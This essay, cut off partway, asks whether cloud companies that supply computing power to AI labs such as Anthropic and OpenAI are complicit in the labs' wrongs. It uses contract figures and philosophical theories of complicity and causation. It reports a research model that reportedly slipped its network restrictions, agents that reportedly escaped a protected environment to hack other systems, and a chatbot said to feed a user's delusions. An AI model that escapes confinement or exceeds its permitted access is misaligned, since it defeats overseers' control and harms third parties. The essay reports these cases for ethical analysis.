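# Complicity and the cloud companies that supply computing power to frontier AI labs

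## What do cloud companies supply to AI labs, and what is complicity?

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that another agent commits. The standard examples are small in scale, such as a getaway driver who waits outside a bank or a clerk who stamps papers he knows are forged. A cloud company that rents computing power to an AI developer is a less familiar possible case. A small number of companies, called frontier labs, develop the most capable AI models. Several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, do most of that work on machines owned by compute providers, which rent out the chips, data centres and networks that labs use to train and run their models. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. The lab decides what to train, but if it did something seriously wrong in building a model, its provider would have supplied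 the means. The question is whether the provider would then deserve blame too.

People disagree about whether frontier labs do anything wrong, so the lab's wrongdoing is a hypothesis here and has to be examined separately. The main philosophical theories of complicity grew out of cases of war, atrocity and ordinary crime, and no philosopher appears to have published work applying them to the computing power used to train AI. Any judgment about the cloud companies therefore has to extend arguments about other cases, and those arguments may fail for cloud companies even if they hold for the original cases.

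### What a lab rents

A large language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. A program feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this over trillions of word fragments, or tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic:

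C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token to make the prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections.

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A good data-centre chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One such chip would need about 9,500 years to train the model. Fifty thousand would need about ten weeks, provided that a very fast network connected them, because they have to exchange results constantly during training.

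A lab that trains at this scale needs a building full of linked chips, with the electricity and cooling to keep them running for months. Electricity is now the usual measure of size, and contracts often state capacity in megawatts or gigawatts. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model, as distinct from the power used to serve the finished model to customers. The final run accounts for only part of it, because experiments, failed attempts and later rounds of training on feedback all use the same sort of machine.

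Labs rent mainly because building is slow and takes enormous capital. The hyperscalers already had sites, power contracts and engineers, and Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Labs that rent still have to commit early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring in (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). A lab that waits may have to buy short-term compute, which Anthropic told investors costs significantly more than multi-year capacity. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and gave that spending as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

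### Who supplies whom

Anthropic's supply contracts are unusually well documented because the company had to describe them to investors before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Published totals differ widely, from the $517 billion in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* to the $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing, in Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November. The larger figure covers leases as well as cloud contracts. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of it is due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Of the $895.4 billion in the previous version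 of the prospectus, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

The individual contracts matter more than the total when considering complicity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the amendment of 2 November. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX figure, from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), is a maximum rather than a minimum. The figures for two young companies, Nscale and Volta, come from press reports. *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) repeats what sources told CNBC about Nscale, whose spokesperson would not confirm the details. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026)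 relies on Bloomberg for Volta.

| Supplier | Value of Anthropic's contract | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | to 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Nscale | $45 billion (reported) | six years from late 2027 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
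| Volta | $10 billion (reported) | six years |

The three hyperscalers in the table account for $276.2 billion of the $895.4 billion, or about 31%. Sean spreads the minimums evenly over the contract periods and gets roughly $34 billion a year. The Google row excludes a further block of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

Anthropic agreed with Amazon on up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom on another five, according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that invests in Anthropic. In the announcement, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud division its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

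Amazon and Microsoft each supply both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. In September 2025 OpenAI valued its partnership with Oracle, for up to 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, at more than $300 billion over five years. The next month OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025 OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract. These are headline values from the companies' own announcements, so they are less firm than the minimum payments in a prospectus.

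The public record gives only a rough idea of how much of this computing power goes into training. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about four-fifths of the spending went into making models. But they add up to $12.1 billion, and Forlini puts Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter at $5.6 billion. A company growing this fast is unlikely to have spent more in the first quarter than in the second, so the half-year compute bill was probably below $11.2 billion. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes research costs other than compute. It also covers experiments that never led to a product.

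There seems to be no public breakdown, by supplier, of how much spending goes to training and how much to answering customers' questions. The split might not be stable anyway, because Anthropic runs software that moves its workloads between chips and clouds. The $110.0 billion owed to Amazon therefore cannot all be counted as help with training, since an unknown part of it pays for answering customers' questions.

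The dependence may also lessen. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company has begun to lease computing power in data centres that outside partners set up and manage for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. However, its existing suppliers Google and Amazon are also among the programme's potential financiers, at $20 billion and $15 billion, behind Broadcom at $42 billion.

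### Landlords, shareholders and rivals

The companies in the table have different relationships with the lab. As far as anyone has reported, Nscale and Volta only rent out capacity, and neither owns shares in Anthropic or has a model of its own. Nscale is a London company that split off from an Australian bitcoin miner in 2024, and its contract gives Anthropic 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips at a site in West Virginia. Volta had launched about a week before its deal became public. Such companies can be major suppliers, since the reported Nscale contract is about as large as Microsoft's minimum.

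Other suppliers own part of the lab. According to Stanciuc, Amazon has put up to $25 billion into Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies were due to hold after the share offering. In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists this alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An investor's money can therefore return to it as payment for cloud services. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

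A stake of this size brings a share of the profits but little formal control. Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic shares that generally carries no votes. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of that class are "primarily strategic business partners". The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. An investor can still have influence without votes. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to papers attached to the prospectus and reported in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

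In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on earlier versions of these arrangements between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and certain rights of consultation and control. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The cloud companies also gained access to sensitive technical and business information. The report predates the contracts in the table, so it is better evidence of the kind of terms these investors ask for than of the terms now in force.

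Some suppliers also build competing models. SpaceX is the clearest example, since its AI division develops the Grok models and it has no reported stake in Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon both compete with Anthropic and own part of it. Anthropic told investors that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warned that they might put their own computing needs first or learn things about its business that would help them compete. It is hard to find a supplier that owns shares in Anthropic but doesn't build competing models. The chipmaker AMD comes close, as it is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying two gigawatts of its processors to run Claude, Anthropic's model. But AMD mainly makes chips and is at most a borderline compute provider.

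Cloud companies also distribute the labs' models, which goes beyond supplying the means to make them. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, where the cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest. The same company can rent out the machines used to make a model, own part of the lab that makes it, and sell the model to customers.

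### The shopkeeper and the crowbar

The terms used to discuss complicity are easiest to learn from an example that doesn't involve technology. A shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man he knows is a burglar. That night, the man uses it to force open a window and steal the silver.

The burglar is the *principal*, the agent who commits the wrong. The shopkeeper is an *accomplice*, an agent who contributes to a wrong that someone else commits. If he bears responsibility for that contribution, he is complicit. If he also went along and leaned on the crowbar while the burglar held the torch, his own act would be part of the burglary, and he would be a *co-principal*, which is more than an accomplice. If he had taken the customer for a carpenter, he would still have supplied the tool, but hardly anyone would blame him for the burglary.

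In the original version, most people would blame the shopkeeper somewhat, but less than the burglar. He knows his customer is a burglar, but perhaps not which house he will rob or when. He may want only the money for the crowbar, not a burglary. The burglar made his own decision and could have bought a crowbar at the shop across the road. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts reduce the shopkeeper's responsibility and which are only excuses. They also distinguish kinds of complicity, from joining in the plan to deliberately ignoring it.

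In the AI case, the lab corresponds to the burglar, the provider to the shopkeeper and computing power to the crowbar. A company counts here as an agent that can know things, make choices and deserve blame, however that blame should be divided among its directors and staff. The three kinds of provider correspond to different kinds of shopkeeper. Nscale and Volta resemble the shopkeeper as first described. Amazon, as a shareholder, resembles one who takes a percentage of the stolen silver and, as a marketplace, one who resells it. A provider with its own competing models is like a shopkeeper who also commits burglaries himself. He is the principal in those burglaries, so blaming him for them doesn't require a theory of complicity.

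A cloud provider differs from a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a burglar in three ways. First, everyone agrees that burglary is wrong, but people disagree about whether what a lab does is wrong. Second, the shopkeeper hands over the crowbar for good, while the provider keeps the chips in its own building and supplies computing power under a contract that runs for years and sets out when it may suspend or end the service. Third, any hardware shop stocks crowbars, but few companies can deliver a gigawatt of AI chips. The first difference makes the provider's position look better than the shopkeeper's, while the other two, on the face of it, make it look worse.

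Complicity in this sense is a moral notion. Criminal law has its own rules about aiding an offence, which vary between countries. A shopkeeper may have done something he should answer for even if no court would convict him, and the same is true of a cloud company that has followed every regulation.

A cloud provider can do wrong without being complicit in anything a lab does. If it guards its data centre so poorly that an intruder copies a lab's model, or if its generators pollute the air of the neighbouring town, it has failed in a duty of its own. One way to distinguish these direct wrongs from complicity is to ask whether the provider would still be at fault if the lab had behaved impeccably. It would be just as blameworthy for the bad security and the dirty air, but it could not be complicit, because the lab would have done nothing wrong. The test does not neatly classify cases where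 a provider takes a risk and no harm follows. A shopkeeper who arms a burglar is reckless even if the police arrest the burglar on his way to the house. Similarly, a provider that rented capacity to a dangerous project that came to nothing might be at fault for risking other people's safety, but it would not be an accomplice to a harm that never occurred.

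## What wrong would a compute provider be complicit in?

A provider can be complicit only if the lab has done something wrong, however much the provider knew or earned. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) treats complicity as a secondary wrong. On his account, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through what the principal does.

Judging a provider starts with the lab's conduct, and critics object to different parts of it. Some think the labs are risking everyone's lives. Others object to haste and broken promises, to harm that AI systems have already done to particular people, or to slow changes in society that no single company causes. Computing power plays a different part in each, so the provider's position depends on which objection is sound.

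### Gambling with other people's lives

The gravest charge is that the labs expose everyone on Earth to a risk of catastrophe that hardly anyone has agreed to. Imposing a risk without consent can be acceptable. Most people accept that drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, because the risk is small, the law limits it and pedestrians also gain from living in a place with cars. Critics argue that a real chance of mass death is a far larger risk, that little law limits it, and that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. If they are right, a lab does wrong by taking that chance when it trains or releases a model, even if no disaster follows.

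On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, made a version of this charge in a San Francisco court. They asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their case relies on statements by the companies and their leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's prospectus, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

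These statements are more relevant to blame than to the size of the risk. A chief executive who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of disaster can't claim he was unaware of the danger. But Amodei's figure covers the future of AI as a whole, not a single training run at Anthropic, and Altman's remark is eleven years old.

Labs that take the danger seriously have a standard reply. Anthropic in particular has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that careful developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to careless ones. This is a claim about total risk. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if the careful lab stays out. If the lab joins in, it adds some risk of its own (a) and may make its rivals hurry (h). It may also make the rivals safer (s), for example by developing methods that they copy. The total becomes:

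R + a + h − s

The reply succeeds only if s is larger than a + h. Suppose R is 10%. If a lab added one percentage point and reduced the danger from its rivals by three, the total would fall to 8%, as long as nobody sped up. If its presence also made the others rush, adding four points, the total would be 12%. Nobody has good measurements of h or s, and a lab is a poor judge of both because it wants to go on working. Several labs could also each sincerely believe they are the careful one.

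A lab might do wrong even if it has correctly calculated that its work lowers the total risk. Gardner imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people unless he tortures one. He sketches an argument that he ought to torture the one, but would still commit a wrong that he would have to justify. If the same holds for AI, a careful lab commits a justifiable wrong and its provider contributes to it. On a stricter view, which judges actions only by their results, a lab that lowers the total risk does nothing wrong, so there is no wrong for its provider to be complicit in.

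If training a highly capable model is itself the dangerous act, rented compute is very close to the wrong, because the lab trains the model on the provider's machines, in the provider's building, over weeks or months. The plaintiffs in San Francisco, however, did not present any defendant as a supplier of computing power. Google and SpaceX both sell capacity to Anthropic, but the plaintiffs group them with the rest as "Frontier AI Companies", and they did not sue Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle at all. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, and renting out chips is not among them. Two of the practices are getting AI systems to improve themselves and building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's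 computers or can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs' choice not to sue the suppliers is weak evidence that the suppliers are blameless. An order against the labs would halt their training no matter whose machines they used, so the plaintiffs had little need to sue the suppliers as well. The court had not ruled on any of the allegations as of 13 November.

### Haste and broken promises

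Racing and breaking a safety commitment are different wrongs, and a lab can do either without the other. The case against racing is that a lab that cuts its testing short because a rival might release first exposes the public to more danger than either lab would choose if it had no rival. Breaking a safety commitment is wrong because governments, customers and employees may have relied on it.

The labs' leaders partly agree with their critics about racing. By late September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Their natural defence is that a company that slows down alone only hands the lead to someone else. Slowing down together carries legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of an illegal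 agreement to do so. The defence is much weaker for a lab that breaks its own commitments, since the lab chose the wording and could have made its promise depend on what rivals did.

OpenAI did stop, briefly, in September 2026. On 20 September a research model in training, which OpenAI had meant to confine to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that run and then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with extra safeguards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,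 no internet access*. (KSL dates the incident to 2 September, which looks like a slip.)

The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that cared only about speed would have patched the gap and carried on. But OpenAI was also under pressure, since Florida had asked a court that month to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The incident also showed that the company had been relying on a faulty safety argument. Three weeks after training resumed, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

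None of this amounts to a broken promise. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. But it described full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. A run without one would fall short of a standard that OpenAI endorses, which is a milder fault than breaking a promise.

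Computing power directly affects a race between labs, because a lab gets ahead partly by renting more chips sooner. Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they help two rivals race each other. If the wrong is a broken commitment, the provider's connection to it depends on what the lab promised. A lab that promised not to train a certain model until it improved its security, and trained it anyway, would have broken its promise on the provider's machines. If the lab had promised only not to release the model before certain tests, and then released it early, the wrong would have begun with the release rather than the training. The provider would still have helped to make the model, and might also be running it for customers.

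### Harm to particular people

A wrong is easier to establish when it has identifiable victims. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. They also allege that OpenAI took days to discover it. KSL reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

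Other cases concern chatbots. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists a breach of OpenAI's duty of care to consumers among the state's claims. Another plaintiff, suing under the name Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She says OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing to restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

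If the allegations are true, the wrong is ordinary negligence, because a company failed to take reasonable care towards people it could have foreseen harming. A lab can reply that it never intended the harm, that the harm was slight, or that it took precautions and promptly admitted what happened. The reply that the harm was slight is fair in some cases. After OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites, the company warned the agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission then said that the agents had reached no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence that its website was affected, according to Condon.

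The labs' lack of intention is a weaker answer. Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that developers bear at least initial responsibility for uses of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't intend them. Taking steps to make the harm less likely may remove that responsibility. Their paper is about civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, but the principle also seems to fit agents that hack without being asked. If it does, the labs' best defence would be the precautions they took.

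These harms depend on compute to different degrees. An agent that breaks into someone else's system during training is running on the lab's machines, which may be rented. A chatbot that feeds a delusion gained its abilities in training, but the conversation itself runs on the compute that serves customers. Some of the alleged wrongs required no compute. If OpenAI ignored Doe's warning, for example, its staff and procedures failed. A provider can therefore help create a product without contributing to the neglect that made selling or managing it wrong.

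In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint*, filed in July 2026, Scott Winters names up to ten unidentified investors as defendants alongside OpenAI and Altman. A cloud company with shares in OpenAI could in principle be among them, but as an investor rather than a supplier.

### Harms with no single wrongdoer

Some harms can't be traced to any one lab. Florida blames OpenAI for a loss of critical thinking among ChatGPT's users, but people who rely on several companies' chatbots might lose the same skills whichever one they used most. Job losses and a public that no longer trusts what it reads could also result from millions of separate choices that each look harmless. A lab can reply that its customers chose to use the product, that stopping alone would change little, and that governments are better placed to deal with the combined effect of everyone's choices.

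The usual model of complicity fits collective harms badly. Williams observed in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (2018) that the law requires a crime and a principal before there can be an accomplice, while a collective harm such as climate change has many accomplices and no clear principal. He still calls the participants complicit, arguing that people who take part in harmful institutions lend them moral support even if their own actions make no noticeable difference. Gardner disagrees because he thinks nobody can take part in another's wrong without causally contributing to it.

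Applied to AI, Williams's account would make a compute provider complicit, along with most people who use a chatbot at work. He does allow for degrees of culpability. In his example, those determined to extract the last fossil fuels are more culpable than wasteful consumers, and a hyperscaler would presumably rank nearer to the extractors. But he doubts that being complicit in this sense means being guilty, and he thinks that blame and punishment suit such cases poorly. His account is therefore a poor basis for blaming a cloud company in particular. In the usual sense of the word, a provider can't be complicit in a harm that has no wrongdoer. It might still be one of many contributors who should answer for their own part in the harm, and a hyperscaler that rents to several labs contributes through all of them.

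### When a dangerous run does no harm

Suppose a lab trains a model that everyone involved has good reason to think is dangerous, and a cloud provider supplies the chips for three months. The model turns out to be docile, the lab retires it a year later, and nobody is harmed.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, would judge the provider by what it could reasonably have expected when it supplied the chips. They argue that morality is meant to guide action, and nobody can act on information that arrives afterwards. In one of their examples, a back-up assassin stands ready in case the first assassin's gun jams. The first shot kills the victim, so the back-up isn't needed, but her part was still potentially essential. The murder happens in this example, but Lepora and Goodin also leave out of the assessment whether the wrong happened at all. A harmless outcome would therefore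 not reduce the provider's blame, which would depend partly on how bad the expected wrong was.

This treats luck fairly, since two providers with the same evidence and the same contract would deserve the same blame even if only one lab's model caused a disaster. It would also protect a provider from blame if its customer looked safe on all the evidence and then caused a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. But someone has to estimate the danger before the run, and informed people's estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously.

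On an account like Gardner's, an accomplice's wrong consists in contributing to the principal's wrong, so there is no complicity unless the principal does wrong. A company that provides computing power for a harmless run might be reckless but would not be an accomplice, like a shopkeeper who supplies a burglar who never reaches the house.

Whether the two approaches disagree depends on what the lab's wrong is supposed to be. Most people would say that someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the chamber is empty. If exposing people to an unjustified danger is a wrong in itself, the lab commits it during the run even if no harm follows, and the provider could be complicit in it on either account. The accounts disagree only if the sole wrong is the harm itself. In that case, if no harm occurs, Lepora and Goodin would still find something to blame the provider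 for as an accomplice, and Gardner's account would not.

OpenAI's run in September shows how quickly the answer can change. If OpenAI had good reason to trust its network restrictions, it took no unreasonable risk in starting the run, and any provider whose machines it used had no wrong to be complicit in. After 20 September, OpenAI knew that the restrictions had failed. Continuing the run would then have been wrong, even if the model had never reached the internet again, because OpenAI would have knowingly exposed outsiders to danger. A provider that supplied the machines could have been complicit in that wrong.

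## Does supplying the means count as contributing to what the lab freely does?

A compute provider accused of helping a lab do wrong can reply that it only rented out machines, and that the lab's staff decided what to train on them, how carefully to test the result and whether to release it. On this view, any harm came from those decisions, and blaming the provider makes no more sense than blaming a paper mill for a libel printed on its paper.

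The reply contains an argument with four steps:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it helped to bring the harm about.
2. The provider supplied the means, but the lab freely chose how to use them.
3. A free choice by a second agent cuts the causal connection between the first agent's act and the harm.
4. So the provider did not help to bring the harm about, and is not responsible for it.

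Some philosophers reject the first step and think that people can be complicit without any causal link. But most of the debate has been about the third step, which concerns intervening agency, where a second agent's free choice comes between the first agent's act and the harm.

### Where the chain might break

The classic statement of the third step comes from *Causation in the Law*, where the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that a "free, deliberate and informed" human act "negatives causal connection" (quoted in Kaiserman 2021, *Against Accomplice Liability*). Suppose someone lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house, and the wind blows it out. A passing arsonist deliberately relights it and kills the person inside. The bomber has done something terrible, and the death would not have happened without him, but under this principle the arsonist's decision breaks the causal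 connection between the bomber's act and the death.

Courts have used the principle in cases closer to supply. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords considered the case of a man who supplied heroin to a user, who then injected himself and died. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, the Lords treated informed adults as able to make their own decisions. The user could have refused the injection, so his choice started a new chain of events.

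Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, extended the idea to accomplices in 1985. Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity* that Kadish separated causes from influences. A cause makes an event necessary, while an influence only makes it more likely. A burglar who accepts a crowbar from a shopkeeper could still have stayed at home, so the shopkeeper influenced the burglary without causing it.

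Kadish thought that the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity because causation can't make helpers liable, so he did not conclude that the shopkeeper is innocent. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) later described the law's underlying view that what another person causes is his doing and not yours, unless you willingly take part in it. On this view, a cloud provider would cause nothing the lab does, and any blame would have to rest on what the provider intended.

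Bazargan-Forward objects that the distinction depends on an implausible picture of the mind, in which free decisions are uncaused and exempt from the laws that govern everything else, including the brain that makes them. Kadish came close to agreeing in 1997, when he admitted that he didn't find the view rationally convincing and guessed that evolution had left people with it.

A more modest version of the principle needs no odd metaphysics. Glanville Williams, the English criminal lawyer whose work is the starting point of *Novus Actus and Beyond*, accepted that behaviour has causes like anything else. He defended the principle as a rule about responsibility, under which an informed adult answers for his own decisions, and no discovery about the brain could refute that. But the rule fits the decided cases badly, because courts don't always treat a free choice as breaking the chain of causation.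 If a gunman holds a hostage in front of him and a police officer fires back and kills her, the officer has acted freely and knowingly. Courts have held the police liable for such a shot in civil law and still treated the gunman as a cause of the death.

### Acting through someone else

Gardner accepts that accomplices contribute causally to what principals do, but denies that this makes them equivalent to principals. If he paid a hitman to kill an enemy, he argues, the killing would be a straightforward consequence of the payment. This is so even though the hitman might change his mind, just as someone who throws a ball affects where it lands even though the wind might change. But only the hitman kills, because Gardner defines killing as causing a death in some way other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. The same holds for torturing, enslaving and destroying, so nobody can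 do them by getting another person to do them.

Training a model seems to belong on that list. Only the lab trains the model, however many chips the cloud company supplies. If the wrong is training a dangerous model, a provider that only supplies machines can be an accomplice at most. Exposing the public to an unjustified risk is different, because someone who equips a dangerous project may also be doing that. Under that description, the provider might be a principal in its own right. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, allows that one person can commit two wrongs at once in this way, one as a principal and one as an accomplice. Critics of the cloud companies therefore have to describe the wrong carefully, because a small change in the description can turn the provider from an accomplice into a principal.

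Moore (2007) argues in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability* for doing away with much of the distinction. He thinks that crimes consist in causing things. To kill is to cause a death, and to steal is to cause someone's goods to move. So a helper who causes a death through the murderer has also killed, and the law can convict her without a special category for accomplices. Moore calls the idea that a free choice breaks a causal chain "metaphysical gibberish". But he also recognises some accomplices who merely raise the chance of a harm without causing it.

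Gardner traces their disagreement to a principle about chains of events. Moore accepts the first of these two statements, and Gardner only the second:

- If x causes y and y causes z, then x causes z.
- If x contributes to y and y contributes to z, then x contributes to z.

The lab's freedom does not absolve the provider on either Moore's view or Gardner's. If Moore is right, and the provider caused the lab to do what it did, then the provider also caused the harm. Its part might be smaller than the lab's, but would be of the same kind. If Gardner is right, the provider contributed to the harm indirectly, which can be a different wrong from contributing directly.

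Both principles also imply that the factory that made the chips contributed to the model, as did the power company and the teacher who taught the lab's engineers calculus. No one would want to blame contributors this far back, so contribution can't be enough for complicity, even if it is necessary, as Gardner thinks.

### The gun trader and the training run

Kaiserman offers a test for who contributes. He starts with an election in which three people all vote for the same candidate. Any two votes would have been enough, so no single vote was necessary, and no single vote was sufficient either. Yet each vote was plainly a cause of the result. Kaiserman concludes that events usually cause things together, and defines this as follows:

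Events X₁, …, Xₙ together cause Y if and only if they are jointly sufficient for Y in the circumstances, and no smaller group of them is.

He calls such a group minimally jointly sufficient. Each event in the group contributes to causing the effect, even if it could not have produced the effect alone.

Kaiserman's main example is a gun trader who knows that a customer wants a gun to kill someone. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but she sells him the gun anyway, and he commits the murder. The sale alone did not make the death certain, because the customer could have lost the gun or changed his mind. His resourcefulness and murderous intentions may not have been enough without a weapon. Combined with the sale, they were enough, and neither they nor the sale was redundant, so the sale contributed to the death. Pulling the trigger was enough by itself, assuming the gun works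 and the victim doesn't duck. Kaiserman therefore says that the customer caused the death, while the trader contributed to a causing of it.

He can then explain why free choices seem to break causal chains. If someone injures a stranger under threat of death, he has no reasonable alternative, so the threat is sufficient by itself for the injury. But someone who accepts a knife and uses it on a stranger could easily have refrained. Saying that his choice broke the chain only means that handing him the knife was not sufficient by itself for the injury, and the person who handed it over may still have contributed.

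Kaiserman doesn't discuss AI, but his test is easy to apply to a training run. In the hypothetical run that needs fifty thousand chips for about ten weeks, the effect is the existence of the trained model. We'll assume that the power stays on and nothing floods.

| What happens | Is it sufficient for the model to exist? |
| --- | --- |
| The provider supplies the machines, but the lab has no plan to use them | No, they stand idle or serve someone else |
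| The lab has its plan, staff, code and data, but no machines | No |
| The lab carries out its plan on the provider's machines | Yes |

Neither the lab's work nor the provider's supply was redundant, so the provider contributed to making the model. The lab's freedom matters only because it explains why supplying the machines was not enough on its own to produce the model. Supplying them could count as causing the model by itself only if the provider left the lab no reasonable alternative to the training run. Contracts can create some pressure. A lab that must pay for capacity even when it is idle, as Anthropic must, has a strong reason to use it. But the lab can use the machines to answer customers' questions or for a safer training run, so this pressure is much weaker than a threat.

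The test also separates help from attempted help. Kaiserman says that if the gun trader's customer loses the gun on the way home and stabs his victim instead, the trader tried to help him kill but did not succeed. Similarly, a provider whose rented chips stood idle during a dangerous training run would not have helped with that run by supplying them. Because there is no public breakdown of training by supplier, an outsider who thinks one of Anthropic's models was wrongly made may be unable to tell which cloud companies contributed to it.

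The phrase "in the circumstances" is the weak spot. Once the machines are running, an engineer who types the command to start training does something rather like pulling a trigger. A provider might argue that its data centre is just part of the background, like oxygen in a fire. Kaiserman concedes that it is important which conditions we treat as background. He holds fixed what nobody could reasonably expect a person to do, such as giving up his own life to spare a stranger an injury. If we extended that idea to providers, it would be hard to treat a data centre as background when its owner built it for one lab and could reasonably have refused. The public electricity grid looks more like oxygen. But a judgment about what someone could reasonably have refused is already a moral one, so the causal test can't be completed before the moral argument begins.

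### A friend and a machine

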